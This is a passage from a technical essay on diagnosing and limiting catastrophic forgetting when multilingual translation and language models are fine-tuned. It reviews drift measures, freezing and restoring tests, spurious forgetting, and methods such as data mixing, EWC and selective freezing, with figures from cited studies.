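A model can represent two languages similarly and still forget very different amounts in each. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 facts about 200 invented authors, then trained it to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of those authors. They varied the language of each step and scored the answers out of 100 for agreement with the facts. The table shows four models, each taught the facts in a different language and then trained to unlearn in English.

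| Language of the facts and the questions | Score before unlearning | Change after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 99 | −55 |
| German | 90 | −41 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 |

When Xiang and colleagues deliberately suppressed facts in a model, Turkish and German, which share the Latin alphabet with English, lost about half their score, while Chinese lost nothing. The early and middle layers still aligned the languages with one another much as before, and the changes were mainly in later layers. Checking only the middle layers would therefore have given little warning that Turkish had lost so much more than Chinese. Because the suppression was deliberate, the experiment is only an analogy for accidental forgetting in translation.

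Bringing languages' representations closer together doesn't reliably improve results either. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained XLM-R, an encoder with 270 million parameters, to give similar vectors to sentences or words with the same meaning. They used four language pairs and seven combinations of training objectives. They then trained each version on an English task and tested it in nine other languages, with three seeds.

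When Veitsman and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a classifier, aligning whole sentences raised topic classification accuracy by 0.10 to 0.15 from a baseline of 0.72. When they trained the whole model on the task, accuracy started at 0.88, and the same alignment changed it by at most 0.01. For part-of-speech tagging with a frozen encoder, ordinary masked-word training with no alignment objective gave the largest gains. They conclude that distances between representations are not a reliable guide to performance. The gradients of the alignment objective and the task were often nearly at right angles. By the dot-product rule for interference, small steps on one then have almost no effect on the other.

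Liu and Niehues tested alignment on translation by fine-tuning both M2M-124 models on the large Southeast Asian dataset while training the encoder to represent translations of the same sentence similarly. On unseen pairs, this turned the smaller model's loss of 7.5 COMET points into a gain. Translation into Indonesian still lost more than ten points in both models. M2M-124 gives the target-language token to its decoder, so changing only the encoder may not fix the problem. For the same reason, a measure of encoder drift could miss the loss in Indonesian.

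### How one language can create a correlation

With few languages, a single extreme one can produce an impressive correlation. These figures are invented:

| Language | Drift | Loss of chrF |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 4 |
| B | 14% | 1 |
| C | 18% | 5 |
| D | 22% | 2 |
| E | 26% | 3 |
| F | 60% | 20 |

The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, is 0.92. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, is 0.37. Without language F, both fall to −0.10, so among A to E, drift gives no useful information about which language lost the most quality.

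F should not simply be dropped from the analysis. It drifted by 60% and lost 20 points, which is the kind of case a diagnosis is meant to find. High drift did flag it, but one such case could be luck. Identifying collapsed languages and ranking moderate losses are separate uses of drift. With only one collapse, this test gives little evidence that drift can identify collapsed languages, and it gives none that drift can rank moderate losses.

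Balani and Panda (2026) ran into the same problem with real data in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained a linear probe on English prompts to recognise harmful requests in a language model, then applied it to nine other languages. The probe did much worse in some of those languages when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. Since the prompts were machine translations, Balani and Panda checked whether poor translation had caused this by translating them back into English and scoring the results with chrF.

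In Qwen2.5-7B, this score had a statistically significant correlation of −0.75 with the probe's loss. Without Amharic, which had both the worst translations and the largest loss, the correlation was −0.46 and no longer significant. The rank correlations calculated from the reported figures are −0.62 with Amharic and −0.45 without it, so using ranks reduces Amharic's influence but doesn't remove it. With only eight languages left, a correlation of −0.46 is compatible with either a strong relationship or none.

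The comparison of languages with similar translation quality is more informative. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all had a chrF of about 68, but the probe lost 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation quality can't explain differences that large. In the same way, a test of drift can compare languages with similar drift and check whether their losses are similar too.

### Setting up a fair test

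A convincing test starts with a model that covers many languages, such as M2M-124 or NLLB-200, and one fine-tuning dataset. Measuring drift on the 997-sentence part of FLORES and quality on the 1,012-sentence part prevents a few odd sentences from influencing both numbers. Each translation direction gets one drift value and a quality loss in both chrF and COMET. Output in the wrong language scores zero, and directions in which the reference model was already failing are listed separately.

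Where to measure drift depends on the translation direction. In M2M-124 the encoder receives no information about the target language, so its drift on English sentences is the same for all 123 languages that English can be translated into and can't be used to tell which of them got worse. For those directions the engineer needs to measure drift in the decoder, including at the position just before the first output word. The engineer should also choose the layer and the drift formula beforehand, because trying four formulas at 24 layers gives 96 correlations, and about five would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

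Translation directions that share a language are not independent observations. Brinton and colleagues found that the variance in average BLEU between target languages was 9.3 times that between source languages in Llama and 3.9 times in Aya. The 132 directions among 12 languages therefore provide much less evidence than 132 independent cases would. The simplest solution is to analyse translation into English and out of English separately, with one point per language. An analysis of all directions should resample whole languages to estimate uncertainty.

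Six or nine languages are too few to test whether drift predicts quality loss across languages. A rank correlation must reach about 0.89 with six languages, 0.65 with ten and 0.36 with thirty to be significant at the 5% level. Even with thirty, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.8. FLORES covers enough languages to test a hundred or more.

The engineer should repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds, save several checkpoints from each run, and calculate the correlation between drift and quality loss across languages separately at each checkpoint. Drift and quality loss both tend to grow during training, so pooling the checkpoints would produce a high correlation even if drift did not predict which languages lost the most quality. A more practical test is whether drift at early checkpoints, when there is still time to stop training, predicts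 quality loss at the end.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Drift is worth measuring only if it adds something to what an engineer can learn more cheaply. These are the main rivals:

| Predictor | How to obtain it | Why it might explain the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Group of direction | Check which languages and pairs the new data contains | Unseen targets and unseen pairs are the most vulnerable |
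| Vocabulary coverage | Share of a language's reference tokens that occur in the new translations | Training lowers the scores of absent tokens |
| Starting quality | chrF and COMET before fine-tuning | Weak directions may be more fragile, but have less to lose |
| Original training data | Sentence pairs per language, where published | Languages with more data drifted less and lost less |
| Script and tokens per word | Run the tokenizer on FLORES | Splitting words into many pieces may weaken a language |
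| Closeness to the new languages | Similarity in the reference model | Related languages may be protected or confused |

One way to allow for such a factor is a partial correlation. If $r_{dq}$ is the correlation between drift and quality loss, and $r_{dz}$ and $r_{qz}$ are their correlations with the other factor $z$, then

$$r_{dq\cdot z}=\frac{r_{dq}-r_{dz}\,r_{qz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{dz}^2)(1-r_{qz}^2)}}$$

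If drift and loss correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at −0.7 with the amount of original training data, then their partial correlation controlling for that amount is (0.6 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.22. Most of the apparent link would then be due to the amount of training data.

Controlling for starting quality needs extra care because the loss is the starting score minus the final one. If the test sentences happen to favour the reference model in some language, that language's starting score and loss will both be too high. This is the same kind of problem as in RTP, and calculating the control from one half of the sentences and the loss from the other half removes it.

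With few languages, adding controls soon becomes uninformative. In Balani and Panda's nine languages, the correlation between the probe's loss and the scarcity of a language's training data was 0.70 after controlling for translation quality, but fell to 0.28 after also controlling for the number of tokens per word. Neither data scarcity nor tokens per word was then significant, so the data could not separate their effects.

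### Predicting languages outside the sample

The most demanding test is whether drift improves predictions for languages left out of the fit. The engineer fits a simple formula that estimates chrF loss from the predictors in the table, using all languages but one, and records the error on the remaining language. Repeating this for every language gives an average error in chrF points. The engineer then adds drift to the formula and repeats the whole procedure. If the average error falls in nearly every seed, drift contains information that the other predictors lack. Leaving out a whole language family at a time is stricter, because otherwise data from Czech can help predict Slovak.

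Stap and colleagues used this method, one language at a time, to predict the similarity between languages from properties of the data. Their best regression model had an average error of 0.031 using only the overlap in source vocabulary, compared with 0.061 for a random input. Using all the data properties lowered the error to 0.021, and adding linguistic distances lowered it to 0.016. Simple counts can therefore recover part of the information in representations, so vocabulary overlap is an important competitor to representation-based measures.

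Along with the average error, a practical score is the number of languages with the greatest losses that drift identifies. Suppose an engineer has 120 languages and can afford human checks in 20. If the 20 languages with the most drift include 15 of the 20 with the greatest losses, drift is useful for choosing which languages to check, even if it ranks the other 100 badly. Picking 20 languages at random would find three or four. Repeating the comparison with the 20 languages that have the lowest vocabulary coverage shows whether measuring drift was worth the effort.

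An alarm threshold also needs testing on a second fine-tuning dataset, and preferably a second model, because the same amount of drift can correspond to different amounts of quality loss after different training. The held-out languages should include many with little training data, because drift would be most useful for languages without reference translations, and those languages usually have little training data too.

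## Finding where the damage lies and whether it can be undone

Even if drift passed all these tests, they would show only that some languages both drift and lose quality, not which part of the network causes the loss. To find the cause, an engineer has to change one part and see how that affects the translations. A freezing test, which Han and colleagues used on language models, keeps one part's weights fixed during fine-tuning. A restoring test, which Ramasesh and colleagues used on image classifiers, puts one part's original weights back afterward.

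Restoring takes much less compute than freezing because it needs no new training. Neither test cleanly isolates one part of a network, because the parts adapt to one another. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by 2 in one layer and by 3 in the next, so an input of 1 gives 6. Fine-tuning changes the two weights to 3 and 2, and the output is still 6. Restoring the first weight alone gives 4, an error that neither the old network nor the fine-tuned one makes. When a part is frozen, training can make the same change through other weights. If the new data requires an output of 9 and the engineer freezes the first weight at 2, training can raise the second to 4.5.

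### Freezing parts of a translation model

In *Freezing Subnetworks to Analyze Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation*, Thompson, Khayrallah and colleagues (2018) measured how well the parts of a translation model can compensate for one another. They trained recurrent encoder-decoders, the design that preceded the Transformer, to translate general text from German, Russian and Korean into English, then fine-tuned them on patent abstracts. They divided each model's 56 million weights into five parts: the encoder, the decoder, the output layer, the source word embeddings and the target word embeddings.

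In German and Russian, freezing any one part changed BLEU on patents by less than a point. In Korean, where the original model scored only 2.7 on patents, freezing the decoder lowered BLEU by 3.8 points and freezing the encoder lowered it by 3.3. Training a single part also worked surprisingly well. The encoder has only 3.7 million weights, but training it alone gained 20.1 points in German, 3.8 fewer than training everything. Its weights had a root-mean-square change of 0.286, compared with the usual 0.052.

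These scores measure learning of the new domain, not forgetting of the old one. But if parts of the model can replace each other in learning, they can probably also replace each other in causing damage. So even if freezing a part barely reduces forgetting, that part may still have caused damage in the original run.

Thompson and colleagues did run one test on the original kind of text. They added random noise to one part of the general model at a time and estimated the loss of BLEU when the noise was as large as the change that fine-tuning had made there. In the output layer, the loss was 1.3 points for Russian, 3.0 for German and 5.5 for Korean. In the other parts, it was never more than 1.7. This suggests that changes of the size fine-tuning makes do the most harm in the output layer, although random noise is a crude substitute for fine-tuning.

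Gu and Feng measured performance on both the new domain and the old one. They trained Transformers mostly on news, then fine-tuned them on laws (Chinese to English, 206,000 sentence pairs), biomedical text (English to French, 53,000) and talks (English to German, 194,000). They divided the network by position, two layers at a time, and by type, such as all feed-forward networks. For each part, they did one run with only that part frozen and another with only that part trained. Freezing any single part other than the output layer made little difference to performance on either domain.

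The runs that trained only one part differed more. Training the feed-forward networks adapted the model well to the new domain but also readily caused forgetting, while training the tables of starting vectors preserved general quality but adapted the model poorly. Training the encoder improved the new domain more than training the decoder, and the upper decoder layers adapted better than the lower ones. Training only the output layer gave poor results on both domains. Since freezing that layer had preserved quality on general text best, it seems to contribute a good deal to forgetting and little to learning, as Han and colleagues later found for missing words.

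Gu and Feng also looked at individual neurons. They estimated a neuron's importance from its output $h$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output:

$$\Theta = \text{average over examples of }\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,h\right|$$

A neuron's importance is its output multiplied by the gradient. This product approximates how much the loss would change if the output were zero. For example, an output of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.2 give an importance of 0.1. To check this measure, the researchers set parameters to zero in order of importance. BLEU usually fell faster when they started with the most important parameters than when they started with the least important, although the two curves crossed in some parts of the network.

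They then ranked the parameters by their importance for general text and split them into ten groups. The most important parameters had moved furthest during fine-tuning, and Gu and Feng conclude that this excessive change causes forgetting. The evidence is only a correlation. A parameter with a strong effect on the loss tends to get larger gradients, so it would move further whether or not the movement caused forgetting. Freezing the important parameters would have tested the claim, but Gu and Feng left that to future work.

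### Restoring layers of a language model

Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, used the restoring test on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer language model from Google. They trained it further on web text in 32 languages from five families. Its average chrF in translating between English and these languages rose from 33.3 to 53.7, while its accuracy on a multiple-choice reading test in the same languages fell from 69.9% to 60.2%. In this model, then, translation was the new ability and reading comprehension was the one it forgot. They restored six neighbouring layers at a time and measured the change from the fine-tuned model:

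| Layers restored | Reading accuracy, points | Translation, chrF |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 6–11 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 11–16 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 25–30 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| 28–33 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 29–34 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

Which layers matter depends on the ability. Restoring layers 11 to 16 recovered more than half of the lost reading accuracy but made translation worse. Restoring the late layers hardly affected reading but removed much of the gain in translation. The last two rows show that the result also depends on how well the layers fit together, since moving the window by one layer changed the loss from 18.5 points to 8.0. In the case with the 18.5-point loss, the final layer kept its fine-tuned weights but received the output of restored layers, so part of that loss is probably a mismatch like the one in the two-weight example.

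The same late layers had the opposite effect in another model. Ahuja and Blevins also trained a separate model for each language family, and the one for Austronesian languages, such as Indonesian and Cebuano, got worse at translating the languages it was trained on. Its chrF fell from 33.8 to 25.0, and 57.5% of its outputs were empty. Restoring layers 28 to 33 reduced empty outputs to 7.0% and raised chrF to 40.3, above the reference model. Moving those layers only halfway back to their original weights produced most of the gain when translating from English (30.4 to 39.2), but when translating into English, chrF rose only from 29.1 to 31.4, compared with 40.0 after full restoration.

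However, when Ahuja and Blevins generated translations from the unrestored model a second time, 38.9% were empty instead of 57.5%, so a restoring test needs a baseline from the same round of generation. Restoring also made the model worse at predicting Austronesian text, though it was still much better than the reference model.

An engineer cannot assume that layers which are good to restore are also good to freeze. Restoring layers 6 to 11 in the five family models raised their average chrF from 44.1 to 45.2, whereas freezing those layers during training lowered it to 43.1. The difference was larger for Romance languages, where the ordinary model scored 54.9, restoring gave 56.4 and freezing gave 49.5. The comparison isn't exact, because the frozen runs also had a higher limit on training steps.

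### Shared neurons and a reshaped last layer

To find where their Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu models differed internally, Gain and colleagues counted how often each feed-forward neuron was active on a given language, then compared these rates between models with cosine similarity. In the middle and upper layers, the similarity between models fine-tuned on different languages was typically above 0.98, so fine-tuning had not given each language its own set of neurons. The figure is less striking than it looks because the rates are never negative, and even two long lists of random rates between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75.

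The differences were concentrated at the top of the network, and the last layer changed most in models that had to write a language the original model wrote badly. In the models translating from English, CKA with the original model on the target text fell from 0.85–0.88 at layer 35 to 0.15–0.29 at layer 36, the last layer. On the English source text, the four models remained similar to one another at layer 36, with an average CKA above 0.95. In the models translating into English, CKA with the original model on the target text was between 0.69 and 0.82 even at the last layer.

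Low CKA alone doesn't show that the changed layer matters, but Gain and colleagues also have evidence from changing the weights. They merged the four models for each direction by adding up their weight changes in various ways:

$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_0+\sum_i \alpha_i\,(W_i-W_0)$$

Here $W_0$ is the original model, $W_i$ are the fine-tuned ones, and $\alpha_i$ sets how much each contributes. The table gives average chrF over the four Indian languages.

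| | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 22.9 |
| Best merged model | 48.5 | 23.7 |
| Separate models, each on its own language | 58.5 | 51.6 |

Merging kept much of the gain when all the models wrote English and almost none when each wrote a different language. The original model's weakness in the Indian languages explains some of this. The original model was already better at translating German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, and with those languages the best merged model scored 48.8, slightly above the original's 46.6. A single model trained on all four together scored 52.8, so the network had room for all of them, but the changes made by separate training were incompatible.

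Gain and colleagues then replaced the last five layers of the merged English-to-Indian model with those of the model fine-tuned for the target language. Average BLEU rose from 3.61 to 7.20 and chrF from 23.7 to 36.4. Replacing five random layers from the rest of the network gave only 4.20 and 25.0. The upper layers therefore hold a disproportionate share of what is specific to the target language. But replacing them closed less than half of the chrF gap to the separate models, so the rest of the gap must come from the lower layers or from a poor fit between them and the new upper layers. The new layers came from a specialised model, not from the reference model, so the experiment shows where a new ability is stored and only indirectly suggests where a forgotten one was damaged.

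### Erased or out of reach

Restoring the old weights can bring back an ability whether or not the fine-tuned weights still contained it. If they did, a much smaller repair may be enough. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies of this idea. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) restored lost capabilities of language models by changing the prompt. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, did so through brief retraining.

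Zheng and colleagues taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they took copies of the model at many points, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The two halves did not overlap, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. The copy taken at the end of the new training still scored 96%. This suggests the model had kept most of the facts but stopped answering the old questions properly, which the brief retraining largely corrected.

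They also froze the starting vectors and the lowest layers, which raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% with no loss on the new ones. Mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%, so freezing alone left much of the problem in place.

In experiments by Palit and colleagues, a model recovered lost facts without being shown any old data. They trained a small Transformer on invented biographies that gave details such as each person's birthplace and employer. They randomly split the possible answers into two halves, giving people in group A answers from the first half and people in group B answers from the second. Once the model had learned all the facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

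Recall of group B barely changed at first. Recall of group A fell to 53% within 30 steps, recovered to 93% as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly fell to 75%. In a version of the network without feed-forward layers, recall of group A dropped as low as 12%. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined only slowly. Even at the lowest point, the correct answer for 97% of the facts about group A still ranked first among the answers from its own half, so it could be outranked only by answers from the other half.

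Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified memory model. Questions about different people have the same form, so their representations share a component. If $\alpha$ is the strength of that shared component, a step of training on the new facts moves the representation $h_a$ of an old fact by approximately

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their own representations. This average is large because all the new answers lie in one half of the vocabulary, so the errors push in the same direction. No term on the right depends on the particular old fact, so all the old representations move together by the same vector.

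A common shift changes each answer's score by the same amount for every old fact. Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 5, the best wrong answer from the first half scores 3, and the best answer from the second half scores 2. If the shift adds 4 to every second-half answer, the best of them now scores 6 and the model gets the question wrong. The correct answer still outscores the wrong answer from the first half by 5 to 3, and removing the shift would make it the highest-scoring answer again.

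The facts come back because of normalisation. Before the output layer, a Transformer rescales each representation to a standard length, so a larger shared part leaves less room for the part that is specific to one fact. If that part has length 1 and the shift has length 3 at right angles to it, rescaling the total to length 1 reduces the specific part to 0.32. Early in fine-tuning this lowers the loss, because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, shrinking their specific parts does harm, and training reverses the shift for old and new facts alike. If $s$ is the length of the shift, Palit and colleagues derive

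$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\left(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}-s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}\right)}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ is the length of the specific part. The two $\bar\gamma$ terms measure how strongly the shared and the specific directions favour the new facts' correct answers over the model's current predictions. The shared term soon drops to about zero, so the shift grows while $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and shrinks once it is positive. In the simplified model without normalisation, the second term disappears, and the model never recovered the old facts.

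Each old fact also moves a little in its own way, depending on which new facts it resembles. Nothing reverses these small movements, and they cause the slow decline at the end. To separate the two effects, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change for facts of the same kind from the score changes of each fact about group A. When recall was at its lowest, this raised it from 53% to 99%. Later in training, only the slow decline remained after the subtraction.

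They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on 422 real facts, and it answered 87% correctly before fine-tuning. One set of new facts gave invented people random employers, birthplaces and languages, and the other covered real products and their manufacturers. They couldn't average over one kind of question here, so they decomposed the change in each weight matrix and removed the largest component, which held about 15% of the squared size of the change.

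| New facts | Steps | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, component removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size had no effect on the old facts. Removing the largest component restored many of them but erased much of the new learning, so the edit may simply have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. For the real products, the model kept 79% of the old facts after the removal, with 66% accuracy on new facts. When ordinary training had reached the same accuracy on new facts, the model still had 72% of the old ones. The edit is better than stopping early, though not by much at that point.

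Recall recovered without any edit only in the run with invented people. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to the link between a product's type and its manufacturer. Just as a car model hints at a carmaker, the type hints at the manufacturer, so in their account the shared direction keeps helping with the new facts and training never removes it. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

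### Whether the same shift could affect translation

Fine-tuning towards a single target language resembles the condition that caused the collapse, because all the correct tokens come from one language's share of the vocabulary, the inputs have the same form, and the network normalises its representations. The collapse was found in experiments on facts, so extending it to translation is an inference. It could explain why Gain and colleagues' English-to-German model probably wrote German when asked for French, but a learned habit of ignoring the instruction would explain this equally well.

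If the parallel holds, longer training on German would probably not bring French back. Many features that German sentences share, such as frequent words and typical word order, help to predict the next German word throughout training, so translation is more like the real products than the invented people.

The experiment would start with a model that translates well from English into both German and French. The engineer fine-tunes it on English to German alone and saves it at intervals. For each saved model, the engineer runs correct French translations from one half of FLORES through the decoder and calculates the average change in each token's score. If a common shift is to blame, subtracting these averages from the scores on the other half should make many correct French words rank first again. The engineer then lets the model translate freely with the same correction and measures chrF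 and the share of output in French. One control would be to subtract random changes of the same size. Another would be a second fine-tuning run with the same number of sentences spread over many target languages, which should cause a much smaller shift.

A quicker version of the test is possible when the lost language has its own script. If a model loses Bengali after English-to-Hindi training, the engineer can block all tokens outside the Bengali script and ask for a Bengali translation. Good Bengali would mean that the model still ranks Bengali words correctly against each other and that Hindi tokens were merely outscoring them. A poor translation would be harder to interpret, because one wrong word early on can spoil the rest of the sentence.

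### An order for the tests

It makes sense to try changing a damaged model's instruction first, since this leaves the weights alone. The engineer can write the instruction in the target language, add an example translation, or supply the first words of the output. If quality returns, the model still has the ability but was failing to select it. Liu and Niehues kept Llama 3 writing in the right language with target-language instructions, but they also used those instructions during fine-tuning, so they may help less with a model that is already damaged. A model such as M2M-124 takes no written instruction, so the engineer can only supply the first words of the output. If none of this helps, the ability may still be recoverable by other means.

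The next test is to retrain a copy of the model briefly on a few hundred sentence pairs in a language that got worse, and the test sentences must be different ones. Bérard's model regained most of its lost BLEU from 100 machine-translated sentences per language, far too few to learn a language from nothing. With more data, it is harder to tell recovery from new learning, because translations share words and grammar in a way that Zheng and colleagues' separate questions did not. Training a model that never knew the language on the same sentences shows how much can be learned from them alone.

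Recovery is likely to be quick but incomplete. In Palit and colleagues' simplified model, rehearsing 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Rehearsal corrected the shift that all the facts shared but did little about the erosion of each one. A translation model that recovered similarly would write Indonesian again but still get many Indonesian words wrong.

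Restoring layers comes last because it takes the most runs to interpret. The engineer restores the original weights of about six neighbouring layers at a time, and also tries the output layer and the input embeddings separately. In a LoRA model, switching off the added matrices in those layers has the same effect. The engineer scores each version on the old directions, the new directions and the share of output in the right language, and compares it with a control that restores the same number of randomly chosen layers. If restoring one window brings back the old quality with little loss in the new directions, those layers are a good place to concentrate a repair. If no window helps, the damage may be spread over many layers, or the restored layers may not fit the others. Repeating the fine-tuning with the original layers frozen can help distinguish these cases, because the rest of the network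 can adapt to them during training.

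## Choosing a way to limit forgetting

A team that still has the reference model can fine-tune it again with a safeguard against forgetting instead of repairing the damaged model. Each of the main methods keeps either the training data, the weights, the outputs or the representations close to the original. The team should try several settings of any method and compare quality on the old and new tasks at each, because a setting can limit forgetting by preventing the model from learning the new task.

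### Mixing in old data

The most direct way to limit forgetting is to train on old sentence pairs along with the new ones. *Language Modelling Approaches to Adaptive Machine Translation* (2024) traces the usual method to a 2017 paper by Chu and colleagues. The engineer trains a general model until it stops improving, then continues training it on old and new data together, repeating the new sentences so that the old ones don't outweigh them.

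In *Improving the Quality Trade-Off for Neural Machine Translation Multi-Domain Adaptation*, Hasler, Domhan and colleagues (2021) adapted strong German–English and English–French Transformers to three new domains each, with about 10,000 sentence pairs per domain. They repeated these pairs 20 times and added the same number of random pairs from the original training data. BLEU varied little with the choice of random sample (standard deviation 0.2). Raising the ratio of old to new data from 10 to 100 did not fully restore quality on news, so adjusting the ratio is a poor way to trade gains in the new domains for quality in the old one.

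Training on a sample of old data takes longer and requires access to that data. For a multilingual model, the sample must also cover the languages at risk. Sampling every direction of M2M-124 would be impractical, but a thousand sentence pairs in each direction between English and the other 123 languages would total only 246,000. A sample that always includes English could itself teach the model the false link from every other language to English, so it should contain some pairs without English. The model is most likely to fail in directions that the sample leaves out, so these need their own test.

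For a language model, most of the old data was ordinary text in one language. Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024), in *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on a mixture of 89,000 sentence pairs between English and German, Russian or Chinese and 89,000 monolingual examples made from whole paragraphs of news commentary. They also fine-tuned it on 89,000 and on 178,000 sentence pairs alone. Average COMET rose from 0.790 to 0.809 with the smaller parallel set, 0.815 with the larger one and 0.818 with the mixture. Human raters would probably not confirm the difference between the last two scores, but the mixture preserved abilities that parallel data alone damaged. Accuracy in writing formal German on request fell by up to 19.8 percentage points with parallel data alone and by 2.5 with the mixture. For informal German, the losses were 11 and 0.7 points. The mixture was also better for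 accuracy on words whose translation depends on earlier sentences. In translation from German, this accuracy rose by 2.1 points with the mixture and fell by up to 7.3 with parallel data alone.

The amount of data cannot explain this, because training on 178,000 sentence pairs did not protect these abilities. But Stap and colleagues tested only the six translation directions they had trained on, so their results don't show whether monolingual text also protects other languages.

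### Restricting the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets fine-tuning change every weight but makes it costly to change the ones that mattered for the old data:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2$$

Here $\theta^*_i$ is a weight's value in the reference model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ estimates the weight's importance as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of old translations. If two weights each move by 0.5, one with $F_i=4$ adds 1 to the sum, while one with $F_i=0.01$ adds 0.0025.

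*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation* (Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2019) applied EWC to recurrent translation models fine-tuned on patent abstracts. Calculating the importance values from 500,000 general sentences took less than an hour on one graphics card. Fine-tuning with EWC needs extra memory for the reference weights and importance values, but translation afterwards needs no extra resources. Across six translation directions, EWC regained 54–85% of the BLEU on general text that ordinary fine-tuning had lost, without lowering BLEU on patents.

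A simpler penalty sets every $F_i$ to 1 and needs no old data. *Domain Adaptive Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (Saunders, Stahlberg and colleagues, 2019) compares this penalty with EWC by fine-tuning an English–German Transformer on TED talks and then on 11,000 sentences about information technology. The table gives BLEU after both rounds of fine-tuning.

| Penalty | News | Talks | Information technology |
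|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 37.8 | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| None | 8.0 | 6.9 | 56.3 |
| Equal for all weights | 32.3 | 22.6 | 56.9 |
| EWC | 35.8 | 24.6 | 57.0 |

Most of the protection came from keeping the weights near those of the reference model, and the importance values added a further 3.5 points on news. Stap and Monz saw no benefit in unseen directions from stronger weight decay, but weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards the reference model.

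EWC looks weaker than data mixing. Hasler and colleagues found that a penalty strong enough to preserve most of the quality on news limited the gains in the new domains. Using both methods worked best. From German to English, the combination scored 44.0 BLEU on news and EWC alone scored 42.0, while both scored about 40 on the new domains. From English to French, the combination beat EWC alone by 0.8 points on news. With the combination, engineers can also change $\lambda$ to shift the model gradually between old and new quality.

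These experiments measured forgetting of a domain within one translation direction. For a multilingual model, the team would have to compute the importance values on data from every language it wants to keep. If it used only German data, weights that matter only for Indonesian would get low importance values, and the penalty would not prevent them from changing.

Selective freezing fixes part of the weights completely. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, developed a version for teaching a language model a new language from unlabelled text. Each column of a weight matrix multiplies one input number, and they give column $j$ the importance

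$$S_j=\lVert X_j\rVert_2\sum_i|\theta_{ij}|$$

where $X_j$ contains the values of that input on a few hundred old examples. A column with weights 0.5 and −0.3 and an input of size 10 scores 8, while one with weights 2 and 1 and an input of size 0.5 scores 1.5. The method freezes the highest-scoring half of the columns in each matrix and trains the rest.

Yamaguchi and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters separately on 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. On English-only tasks, the smaller model lost 3.4% of its score on average, against 20.3% after full fine-tuning. It also learned the new languages at least as well, scoring 31.0 for translation from English on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, compared with 30.7 after full fine-tuning and 20.1 before training. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, preserved English nearly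 as well but did not improve translation from English (19.9).

Choosing the right columns accounted for much of the benefit. On tests of chat and instruction following, the smaller model lost 34.1% with full fine-tuning, 18.2% with random columns frozen and 5.9% with the highest-scoring columns frozen. Using 128 old examples instead of 500 made a negligible difference. Failure meant answering English questions partly or wholly in the new language. This happened in 1.0% of answers with the selected columns frozen, and in 6.4% and 16.9% with two rival methods of partial updating.

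The share of frozen columns controls the balance between keeping old abilities and learning the new language. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend freezing 50% for general use, at least 60% when English abilities matter most, and under 40% when the new language does. They did not test whether the models could still translate into other languages, or compare freezing with data mixing. The method also leaves the output layer trainable, so words absent from the new data can still lose probability. Combining freezing with a larger $\varepsilon$ for that layer would be an easy experiment.

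### Holding the outputs

Distillation trains the new model to give about the same token probabilities as the reference model. A common form adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\beta\sum_k p^{\text{ref}}_k\,\log\frac{p^{\text{ref}}_k}{p_k}$$

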